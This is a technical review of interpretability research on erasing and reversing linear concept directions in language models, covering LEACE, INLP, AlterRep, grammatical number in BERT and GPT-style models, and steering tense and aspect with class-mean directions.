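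"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" also applies LEACE to every layer of a model, which is possible because the method does so little damage. It is fitted to one layer after another, since erasing in one layer changes the activations in the next. In LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, removing part of speech from every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with the frequency of each token alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should do better than that, so some of the increase may come from giving later layers activations unlike those in training.

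### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri and colleagues used INLP to trace grammatical number through BERT on Wikipedia sentences. Number has only two values, but they needed between 13 and 70 rounds to erase it from each layer after the embeddings. The table shows how many percentage points agreement accuracy fell when they erased number at the noun or at the blank where the verb belongs.

| Layer | Erased at the noun | Erased at the blank |
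|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions from these layers never caused a drop of more than about one point. The larger drops therefore come from removing the specific directions that the probes found.

At layer 8, neither erasure lowers performance by more than four points, so BERT must hold number in several places at once, or mostly at other words. The attention experiments support this. Blocking attention in a single layer had practically no effect, whereas blocking all attention to the noun did the most harm when it spanned layers 2 to 8. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the transfer takes place between layers 3 and 8, but concede that they can't locate it more precisely.

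They also looked at why the directions for nouns and verbs are not interchangeable. In the first six layers, the weight vectors of the noun and verb probes point in roughly opposite directions, and a probe trained on verbs systematically gives the wrong grammatical number for nouns. One reason may be that some words, such as "hit", are singular as nouns but plural as verbs. In later layers, the two vectors are close to perpendicular.

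A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could detect grammatical number in both, and at the blank as well. But removing the probe's directions at the blank had little effect on agreement. A general "number direction" can thus reveal number throughout the sentence even though BERT does not rely on it to choose the verb.

### The problem of correlated information

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe rarely isolates the feature it is trained to detect, so removing the probe's direction also removes other information. They prove that this can happen even when the feature alone would allow perfect classification.

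Suppose each activation has two entries, one for number (positive for plural) and one for whether the subject is a person (positive for yes). The examples nearest the boundary are plural people at (1, 1) and singular objects at (−1, −1), while plural objects at (5, −1) and singular people at (−5, 1) are further out. The number entry alone classifies every example correctly. But a probe that maximises the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples will weight both entries equally, because this increases that distance from 1 to about 1.4.

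Removing the direction (1, 1) then moves plural people and singular objects to the same point, (0, 0), which erases the difference between people and objects there along with number. Plural objects move from (5, −1) to (3, −3), so number now affects the entry that used to be about people. Later rounds have to remove that entry as well.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that could not have learned to use a certain property. In one case the task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words, which they held constant during training. Erasing negation should have made no difference to this classifier. But when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, enough rounds of INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded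 that the classifier relied on negation. The random-direction control does not prevent this mistake, because random directions have no particular connection with the correlated information.

One response is to remove only the direction between the class means, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the other relations between words less.

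*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) then reran the BERT tests with all three erasers. The table gives the percentage of words BERT still predicted correctly after the targeted removal, followed by the percentage after removing random directions.

| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
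|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, which is unsurprising after more than 760 projections in a 768-dimensional space. With the other two erasers, targeted removal always did more harm. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but far less than the first study suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowered the score by 87 points in 2020 and by 7 with LEACE, and for the 45 tags the drop shrank from 82 points to 23. Most of the original damage probably came from the other information that INLP deleted.

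Even a gentler eraser such as LEACE removes information that correlates with the erased feature. If the plural subjects are mostly people, erasing number will also remove part of the information about whether the subject is a person, because no method can make number unpredictable while keeping something that predicts it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that protects the connection between the activations and a second label, but someone has to know what needs protecting and label it. For grammar, a simpler solution is to use minimal pairs.

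The objection is also weaker against the study of number in BERT than against amnesic probing in general. Erasing information about whether the subject is a person should not by itself make a model give "are" a higher probability than "is". Lasri and colleagues also removed dozens of the verbs' number directions from nouns, and agreement did not suffer, so removing that many directions with INLP is not enough to ruin the activations. This check can't rule out that the nouns' own number directions also carry something else that matters for the verb.

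### A noun without number

Canby and colleagues think the problem is erasure itself. In BERT's final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness, where a score of 1 for an erasure would mean that separately trained probes assign equal probability to singular and plural. The method that scored 1.00 uses the same classifiers to push activations toward the opposite grammatical number instead of erasing number. In response to Kumar and colleagues, they argue from this result that the worst faults belong to methods that remove a feature and are no reason to abandon all probe-based interventions.

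They suggest that erasure does badly because no real sentence corresponds to its result. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence, so we can compare its activations with the edited ones. English has no noun without number, so erasure allows no such comparison. The probes that check the edit were never trained on activations with number erased, so their outputs may be arbitrary, and the low score might be due as much to the probes as to the eraser. The model's later layers weren't trained on such activations either, so their outputs may also be arbitrary.

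It is unclear what erasing number would mean in a model that treats singular as the default. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed dictionary features for "plural" from Pythia-70M's activations at plural subjects, and the model then produced singular verbs. Removing the features for "singular" had less effect. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. They infer that these models mark plural and largely leave singular unmarked.

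If that is right, erasing the plural mark would in effect make the subject singular. Accuracy would fall towards 0% on plural sentences and hardly change on singular ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the average would be near 50%, the same as if the model were guessing. Distinguishing these outcomes requires separate figures for singular and plural subjects. The result also depends on the eraser, because INLP sets the activation to zero along each direction it removes, whereas LEACE moves it to the average of all activations, which lies somewhere between singular and plural.

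## Reversing a feature to its opposite value

An accuracy of 50% after an erasure is ambiguous, because an edit that ruined the model's activations would also reduce accuracy to chance. Reversing the feature should instead push accuracy towards 0%. General damage is unlikely to do that, because a model that is wrong nearly every time must still track the subject's number and apply it backwards.

### The reflection edit

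The edit starts from the directions that INLP finds. Write them as b₁ to b_k, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The dot product b_j · h is the activation's coordinate along direction j, and the edit is

h′ = h − α Σ (b_j · h) b_j,

where the sum runs over the k directions and α is the strength. Each of these coordinates is multiplied by 1 − α, while everything at right angles to them stays as it was. With a single number axis on which plural is positive:

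| Strength | A plural subject at 3 moves to | A singular subject at −3 moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | −12 | 12 |

A strength of 1 is ordinary erasure, a strength of 2 gives the exact mirror image, and a higher strength goes past that point. Unlike an edit with a probe's gradient, this edit needs no target value, because the sign of the coordinate determines which way it moves.

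The formula assumes that singular and plural values are symmetric around zero. Suppose instead that singular subjects sit at 1 and plural ones at 5, with the boundary at 3. Strength 2 moves them to −1 and −5, which are both on the singular side. The model would then choose singular verbs for both, and accuracy on a balanced test set would be 50%, the same as after an erasure. A higher strength would push both further from the boundary. A similar problem could arise if a model marks plural and treats singular as the default, because singular subjects might then sit near zero, where multiplying the coordinate changes little.

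Reflecting around a midpoint m instead of zero fixes the first problem:

h′ = h − 2 [b · (h − m)] b.

In the example, m is at 3 on the axis, and the edit swaps 1 and 5.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced this kind of edit under the name AlterRep. The property they changed was not number itself but whether a word lies inside a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun. Take this sentence:

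- The skater the officers love ___ happy.

The blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so its verb should agree with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the blank as part of the clause, the verb should become plural to agree with "officers".

To find the directions, the researchers generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, along with control sentences that used nearly the same words but had no relative clause. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and outside one in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a classifier could not succeed by memorising words. All the verbs were in the past tense, where forms like "liked" are the same for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were less likely to encode grammatical number by accident.

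AlterRep then makes two versions of the activation at the blank, one with all its coordinates on the "inside" side of the classifiers' boundaries and one with them all on the "outside" side. At strength 4, a coordinate of 3 or −3 becomes 12 in the first version and −12 in the second. Because the directions are at right angles, moving along one does not affect the coordinates on the others, so every classifier labels both versions as intended. AlterRep's strengths are on a different scale from those in the table above. Its strength 1 is the exact mirror image, so its strength 4 is as large a reversal as strength 5 in the table.

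Ravfogel and colleagues made three predictions. First, when the two nouns differ in number, the "inside" version should produce more agreement errors and the "outside" version fewer. Second, when the nouns match or there is no relative clause, neither version should have an effect. Third, if BERT has a general notion of a relative clause, directions learned from one type of relative clause should work on the others.

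They measured the wrong verb form's share of the two forms' combined probability, which was 8% before any edit. Using eight directions, the "inside" version raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. The "outside" version lowered it by at most 2 points, at layer 6, which was within the margin of error. There was little room for improvement, since BERT already preferred the right verb in 95% of cases. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the "outside" version lowered this share by up to 16 points and corrected up to 30% of the choices.

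The other two predictions also held, although the effects were smaller when the directions came from a different type of clause. Eight random directions produced very small changes, which did not follow the predicted pattern. In every layer after the embeddings, classifiers detected with over 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause, but the edits had the predicted effects only in layers 5 to 8.

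The increase from 8% to about 22% shows that clause boundaries influence agreement, but BERT still favours the right verb most of the time. The reversal may be incomplete partly because the edit covered only one position in one layer, so later layers could bring in the original information from other words. The sentence also still contained a singular "skater", whose number the edit did not target.

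### Reversing the subject's number

Hao and Linzen applied the reflection to grammatical number. They used the same collection of sentences, such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy", and hid the main verb. For each layer of BERT, they ran INLP on 4,000 activations from the subject's position, half singular and half plural. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh samples. They tried strengths of 2, 3 and 5 with two, four and eight directions. The results below are for strength 5 and eight directions, the combination with the largest effect.

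| Edit at layer 8 | Correct verbs (%) | Incorrect verbs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| Subject only | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| All positions | 15.4 | 84.6 |

If the test sentences are split evenly between singular and plural, an error rate of 84.6% means BERT got at least 69% of each kind wrong. The edit must have worked in both directions, so the mirror-image assumption seems roughly right for BERT at this layer.

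The 57.5% for the subject alone looks like the result of an erasure, but it is probably an average over two very different groups of sentences. Compare:

- The author that the teachers admire is happy.
- The author that admires the teachers is happy.

In the first sentence, only "author" shows that the subject is singular. In the second, "admires" also shows this, so it is a redundant cue. Without a redundant cue, editing the subject alone brought accuracy close to zero in layers 0 to 6. With one, editing the subject had no effect, either alone or together with the embedded verb. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads the subject's number over several positions when the sentence has a second cue.

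Editing the embedded verb may also have failed to help because the directions came from nouns. Lasri and colleagues found that in later layers BERT encodes number in verbs along directions nearly perpendicular to those for nouns. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same directions were enough at layer 8 once the edit covered every position.

In layers 10 to 12, edits with these directions had no effect, even when applied to all positions. Hao and Linzen suspected that the subject's position was the wrong place to look for the directions, so they ran INLP again on activations from the main verb's position and edited the activations at the blank. Accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. So by the last layers, the grammatical number that BERT uses has moved from the subject to the verb. Lasri and colleagues had found the same with erasure on Wikipedia sentences.

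Hao and Linzen point out that a failed edit can never prove that BERT does not encode number linearly, because BERT may use a linear encoding that INLP did not find. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they might have drawn that conclusion about the upper layers. Ravfogel and colleagues add that the later layers are non-linear and may transform an edited activation in ways that a linear analysis can't predict.

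Hao and Linzen got results similar to their main ones in 25 versions of BERT that other researchers had trained from different random starting weights.

### Side effects on other words

To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen also edited the activations of number-neutral words (all words other than nouns and verbs). They measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct word a lower probability. Reflecting the activations along the eight number directions had no effect on perplexity, but reflecting them along eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8 on average, meaning the probability of the correct word fell to about a fiftieth of its original value.

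This is good evidence that the number directions are unusual, since most sets of eight directions evidently carry something BERT needs. It is weaker evidence that the edit changes only number in nouns and verbs. A preposition has no number, so its coordinates on the number axes may be close to zero, and multiplying them by −4 would then have little effect. Nouns and verbs have larger coordinates, but the test leaves them out, so it can't show whether reversing the number of "author" also changes, for example, how strongly the activation encodes a person.

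The result also changes how to interpret the random directions in the AlterRep experiment. They barely changed the balance between "is" and "are", but that measure would not show whether an edit had made both verbs much less likely.

### Does a linear encoding determine agreement?

Earlier edits had mostly caused small drops in accuracy. Hao and Linzen take this to mean that linear encodings only influenced the model's behaviour in those studies, whereas in their own study the linear encoding of number "determines" which verb BERT chooses. Millière, more cautiously, calls this line of research as a whole "preliminary evidence" for claims about syntactic features.

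Strength 5 is a problem for the stronger claim, because an edit that overshoots can reverse the verb even if the linear encoding is normally the smaller influence. Suppose BERT predicts a plural verb whenever x + c is positive, where x is the coordinate on the number axis and c is evidence from elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form. For a certain plural subject, x = 1 and c = 2, so the number axis supplies only a third of the evidence. At strength 2, x becomes −1 and the sum is 1, so the verb stays plural. At strength 5, x becomes −4 and the sum is −2, so the verb becomes singular. Hao and Linzen report the same pattern at lower strengths, but with smaller effects.

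Overshooting also produces activations that BERT would never compute on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) examines when this matters. If later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, −12 has the same effect as −3 and the overshoot is harmless. But an unnatural value can activate parts of the network that are otherwise inactive.

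They build a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One entry of its activations is always 0 or 1. An edit meant to turn a certain B into an A changes this entry from 0 to −0.5, which activates a unit that no natural input activates. The network then outputs "A", so the edit looks successful. But if the entry stays at 0, the unit stays inactive and the output does not change. The edit therefore worked through a mechanism the network does not normally use to identify an A.

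Nobody has shown that this happens in BERT at strength 5. Ravfogel and colleagues saw no significant changes in their control sentences with an edit of the same relative size, but they saw more errors in those sentences when they increased the strength from 4 to 6 and 8. They suspect that such large edits move the activations too far from their natural range.

Another limitation is that the sentences follow templates. Hao and Linzen acknowledge that in ordinary text the choice of verb may also depend on which words tend to occur together or on the wider context.

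AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness in Canby and colleagues' comparison, which used Wikipedia sentences. BERT chose the right verb in 98.6% of the sentences before the edit and in almost none after it, at most of the strengths tested. Completeness and selectivity were best balanced at a strength of 0.1, which would move a coordinate of 3 to −0.3. Separately trained probes already predicted the opposite grammatical number from activations that had barely crossed the boundary.

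These results are for BERT's final layer, where a linear encoding is easiest to find because little computation remains before the model scores the words. In layers 1 to 9, gradient edits with non-linear probes were more reliable than AlterRep, and Canby and colleagues suggest that the encoding in those layers may be less linear. However, they edited only the blank, and according to Lasri and colleagues, BERT does not rely on the grammatical number encoded at the blank until about layer 9.

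### The same edit in newer models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, reversed grammatical number in six autoregressive models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Without using a probe, the method finds a direction along which the activations vary a lot and to which the model's preference for plural over singular verbs is sensitive. One direction was enough in every model. The edit reflects activations along this direction around their mean, without overshoot. The mean lies about midway between singular and plural when the two are equally common.

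The table shows results at the layer where reversal had the largest effect, which was always late in the network. AUC here is the probability that the model prefers a plural verb more strongly after a randomly chosen plural subject than after a randomly chosen singular one.

| Model | AUC before | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
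| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

If removing the axis left the model at chance, the AUC would be about 0.5, but the values are far lower. This is probably because each prompt contains a distractor with the opposite number to the subject, as in "The key next to the cabinets". A model that has lost the subject's number may follow the distractor and favor the wrong verb. A score below chance could therefore result from either erasure or reversal. Better evidence for reversal is that it scored lower than removal in all six models.

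This objection is weaker against Hao and Linzen's result. The collection they drew on includes sentences whose two nouns have the same number, and in those sentences a model that followed the distractor noun would still choose the right verb.

For "The key next to the cabinets", reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75, a log odds-ratio of about 6.5. Their combined probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, so the edit did not disrupt the prediction.

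Schiffman also tried the edit while the models wrote longer texts. At each step, the procedure checked whether "is", "are", "was" or "were" was a likely next word. If so, it estimated the smallest edit strength that would make the opposite grammatical number slightly more likely. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". Llama wrote "artificial intelligence have", although "have" was not among the four verbs used to find the axis. This suggests that the axis carries number more generally, not just a preference among those four verbs.

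The new results largely resolve the concern about overshooting, at least for late layers, because the exact mirror image was enough. They do not settle whether a single axis determines agreement throughout a model. In GPT-2 Large, the edit acts on the final activation, where the preference for plural verbs is a weighted sum of the entries, so an axis that controls this preference must exist. Edits in the early layers had little effect in any of the six models. This may be because Schiffman edited only the last token of each prompt, and information about the subject's number may not have reached that token yet.

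## Directions from class averages, and steering tense and aspect

Subtracting the average singular activation from the average plural one gives a direction for grammatical number without training a classifier. Arora and colleagues describe this direction and three others computed directly from the averages and the spread of the activations.

| Method | Direction | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | μ₁ − μ₀ | yes |
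| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) | yes |
| First principal component | the unit vector a with the largest sum of [a · (h − μ)]² over all activations h | no |
| 2-means clustering | c₁ − c₂ | no |

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average plural and singular activations, and μ is the average of all the activations. Σ is the covariance matrix within a class, which measures how the entries vary together among activations with the same grammatical number. The 2-means algorithm sorts activations into two groups so that each lies as close as possible to the centre of its group, and c₁ and c₂ are the two centres.

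The difference in means isolates number only if plural and singular sentences are alike, on average, in every other respect. LDA assumes that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. Multiplying the difference in means by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to number. The result points in the same direction as the vector w that LEACE uses to measure a feature.

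The other two methods depend on number being the main thing that varies. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, while the second is 3 or −3 depending on the topic. The first principal component then points along the second entry, and 2-means splits the sentences by topic rather than number.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran into this problem with true and false statements in LLaMA-2. In datasets where little else varied, the first two principal components separated true statements from false ones. But when they took activations at the last word instead of the final punctuation mark, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" clustered together.

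### Averages compared with probes

In Arora and colleagues' tests, the difference in means had the strongest effect on the choice of word among the four directions, and LDA had the weakest. An earlier example may explain why. The activations in that example had two entries, s + n and n, where s was grammatical number (+1 or −1) and n was how common the noun is. The best probe's weights were (1, −1), and an edit along them changed n as well as s.

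If plural and singular nouns are equally common on average, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0). Adding this difference to a singular noun's activation changes s from −1 to +1 and does not change n. But if each entry has a little noise of its own, LDA gives almost exactly the same direction as the probe, (1, −1), so it has the same side effect.

Marks and Tegmark tested this difference on truth. They took the directions from statements about cities, added each one to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved towards calling those statements true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident that the false statements were true as it is about true ones.

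| Model | Edit | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | false to true | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | true to false | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | false to true | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | true to false | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The two kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so the gap in the smaller model could not have been predicted from accuracy. Most of the gap disappeared in the larger model.

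A blog post from EleutherAI gives a mathematical reason to prefer the difference in means. Suppose later layers read number as a weighted sum β · h, with unknown weights β. A step of length 1 along a unit vector u changes this reading by β · u. If the reading predicts the labels better than a constant guess does, its average must be higher for plural sentences than for singular ones, so β · (μ₁ − μ₀) is positive. A step along the difference in means therefore always raises the reading. Any other direction has a part perpendicular to the difference, and for some possible β that part would lower the reading by more than the rest of the step raises it.

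This holds even when the labels contain errors, or when the model's category only partly matches the linguist's. But it assumes that the model reads number linearly, and it guarantees only the sign of the change. An edit could still be too weak to change the verb's number, or it could also affect other things.

### What else an average picks up

Minimal pairs are the best way to keep unwanted content out of a direction. Subtracting within pairs cancels whatever the two members share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For example, "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" have the same distractor and topic, which both drop out of the difference. With unrelated sentences, topics cancel only if they are equally common in both classes.

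Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much steering suffers when the examples are skewed toward some topics. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the average over all classes from the average for the target concept. In one version of the data the topics had their natural proportions, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. The skew cut the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, on a scale up to 2. The cosine between the skewed vector and the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic direction.

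Removing the topic direction by hand brought the score back to 0.583, but this requires topic labels. Xenos and colleagues also tried a method that needs only the concept labels, which scored 0.543. It finds a subspace in which the target class's activations vary a lot and the other classes' activations vary little, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in that subspace. They did not test grammatical features, but class averages are computed the same way for tense as for any other label.

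With paired data, a researcher can check whether a direction is likely to steer reliably before using it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences within individual pairs pointed the same way as their average, and where the two classes separated well along the average direction.

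### A vector for each tense and aspect

English number has two values, so one difference covers it. Tense is less simple, since a sentence that is not in the past may be in the present or the future. English grammar combines three tenses with four aspects:

| Aspect | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | writes | wrote | will write |
| Progressive | is writing | was writing | will be writing |
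| Perfect | has written | had written | will have written |
| Perfect progressive | has been writing | had been writing | will have been writing |

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) looked for these values in two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They collected 1,543 labelled sentences, each with a single combination of tense and aspect. A corpus annotated by linguists supplied 692 of them, but it had fewer than ten examples of some combinations, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write more.

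They adapted a method from Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which gives each value its own vector instead of one vector per pair of opposites. For a value such as "past", with average activation μ_past and covariance Σ_past, the direction is

w_past = Σ_past⁺ μ_past, scaled to length 1.

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because the latter does not exist when there are fewer sentences than dimensions. Standard LDA compares two classes, but this variant uses only the sentences that have the chosen value. If the activations are centred on their overall average, as they were for the study's probes, the class mean measures how past-tense sentences differ from sentences in general.

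The method computes each vector separately, so it doesn't impose a particular arrangement on the tenses. When Klerings and colleagues projected Qwen's activations for new sentences onto the three tense vectors, the sentences formed three clusters. Differences between the tenses accounted for 72% of the variance along these axes. The four aspects also formed clusters, and differences between them accounted for 70%.

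Klerings and colleagues compared tense and aspect by using future minus past as a tense axis and progressive minus perfect as an aspect axis. In layer 7 of Llama, the cosine between these axes was 0.02, which is almost a right angle. Across all such contrasts, in the layers where steering worked best, the mean cosine was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. They conclude that both models largely encode tense and aspect in independent subspaces.

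However, a cosine of 0.02 is weak evidence for any special organisation. Llama's activations have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied Park's framework to emotions and to lists of unrelated words. "Joy" and "sadness" came out at right angles, although one would expect them to be opposites. The lists of unrelated words also came out at right angles.

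Because the cosine between the tense and aspect axes is near zero, a step of 25 units along the tense axis should shift an activation by only 0.5 units along the aspect axis. Steering the tense should therefore not change the aspect.

### Three steering rules

Klerings and colleagues tested their directions by steering. At each step of generation they edited the activation at the last token, in one layer, before the model chose the next word. Write t for the unit vector of the target value, s for that of the source value (the one the sentence would otherwise have) and α for the strength. The three rules are:

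- Add the target: h′ = h + αt
- Add the target and subtract the source: h′ = h + αt − αs
- Add the target and remove only the source component: h′ = h + αt − (s · h)s

Suppose an activation has a component of 8 along the "present" direction, and the edit towards "past" has a strength of 25. The table shows the component along "present" after the edit, first if the two directions are at right angles and then if their cosine is 0.2.

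| Rule | Right angles | Cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the target | 8 | 13 |
| Also subtract the source | −17 | −12 |
| Remove only the source component | 0 | 5 |

The second rule subtracts 25 units when only 8 are present, which leaves the activation far on the other side of zero, perhaps further than any real sentence would put it. The third rule removes exactly the amount present, which is the same operation as one round of INLP. If the source and target directions overlap, adding the target puts some of the source back.

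On average, subtracting the whole source vector made steering 4% less successful in Llama and 12.5% less successful in Qwen than adding the target alone. It also changed the other property more often. Removing only the source component mostly avoided both problems, but had no clear advantage over adding the target alone.

The paper gives two conflicting explanations for why removing the source did not help. In one passage, it argues that removal should have helped if the directions were truly at right angles, so perhaps they overlap or the target dominates. In the conclusion, it says that removal is unnecessary because the directions are nearly at right angles. The example favours dominance, since a target coordinate of about 25 outweighs a source coordinate of 8 even when the source is left in.

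### How often steering worked

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, the model wrote a free sentence in response to one of 83 prompts such as "Generate a single sentence:". In the second, the prompt contained two sentences, each written twice, and the model had to repeat a third. In the third, the prompt contained two sentences, each rewritten in another tense or aspect, and the model had to rewrite a third the same way. In these two few-shot tasks, steering often had to counteract the pattern in the examples.

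Efficacy here is the share of outputs that have the target value and are not degenerate, meaning that they contain a verb and do not repeat themselves too much. For free sentences it was:

| Model | Tense (%) | Aspect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94 | 66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 51 |

In the few-shot tasks, efficacy at the best settings ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen.

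The scores for free sentences start from a higher baseline than those for the few-shot tasks, because every sentence already has some tense and aspect. If the scores average over all targets, a model that ignored the steering would still get about a third of the tenses and a quarter of the aspects right. For the few-shot tasks, Klerings and colleagues left out sentences that already had the target value, so some of the difference between the tasks may come from the scoring. All the scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried every layer and many strengths and reported the combination with the highest efficacy.

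Aspect may be harder to steer than tense because English spreads it over several words. The first word of the verb always determines the tense but often not the aspect. For example, "has" can begin both "has written" and "has been writing".

Selectivity, the share of outputs in which the edit succeeded and the other property stayed the same, averaged less than 50%. Klerings and colleagues take this to mean that steering one property often changes the other, despite the near-zero cosine. But failed edits also lower selectivity under this definition, so selectivity cannot exceed 18% where efficacy is 18%. This also guarantees part of the correlation they found between efficacy and selectivity. Dividing selectivity by efficacy would measure side effects alone.

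### Why the models need different strengths

Steering required strengths between 5 and 25 in Llama and between 100 and 250 in Qwen. Qwen's activations are generally longer vectors, and in both models they grow from layer to layer. A transformer rescales each activation before passing it to attention or the MLP, so the effect of a step depends on its size relative to the activation. Adding 25 units at right angles turns an activation of length 50 by about 27 degrees, but one of length 500 by only about 3 degrees.

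The part of the activation that encodes the original tense or aspect grew with depth in much the same proportion, so an edit in a later layer must be stronger to override it. Xenos and colleagues avoid some of the work of tuning the edit's strength by setting it as a fraction of the length of each token's activation.

The usable strength also depends on how many tokens an edit changes. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) steered a Gemma model with differences in means and looked for the strength at which its text broke down. The largest usable factor was 50 for the last prompt token, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 3 for the prompt and output together.

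Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that any steering of a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly makes its predictions worse on average, because they were already as good as they could be. When the steering strength is small, the increase in loss is proportional to the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the increase to a quarter.

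In the same model, most words related to the target first become more likely and then less likely as the strength increases, while a few keep gaining. In a real transformer, an activation h steered along v eventually satisfies

(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ ≈ v / ‖v‖.

The prompt affects the prediction only through h, which has dropped out, so the model gives the same next-word probabilities whatever the preceding text. If it always picks the most likely word, it will repeat that word again and again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the predicted patterns in eleven language models, but they tested concepts such as joy and depression rather than grammatical features.

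Degenerate text can also appear at moderate strengths, because each steered word becomes part of the input for the next. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports higher perplexity and more repetition as the effects of steering build up over a text. As remedies, it proposes restoring each activation's original length after the edit and capping how far the activation can extend along the steering direction. Klerings and colleagues tried choosing words at random in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, but this did not reliably prevent degeneration.

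### Steering just before the verb

To find out where steering works best, Klerings and colleagues examined a few sentences closely. In one, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while they steered it towards the past tense. The results below are for adding the target only.

| Where they steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
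| Last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| Final tokens during generation | It was a day… |

In "It is snowing", the activation at "It" determines the next word, so an edit there can replace "is" with "was". An edit at "is" comes too late to change the tense, because the model has already written that word and "snowing" is the same in the past and the present.

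Continued steering explains the last row. The word "was" settles the tense, but the edit keeps pushing each following word towards whatever the direction contains. "A day" is a common way to continue a story in the past tense and is unrelated to snow.

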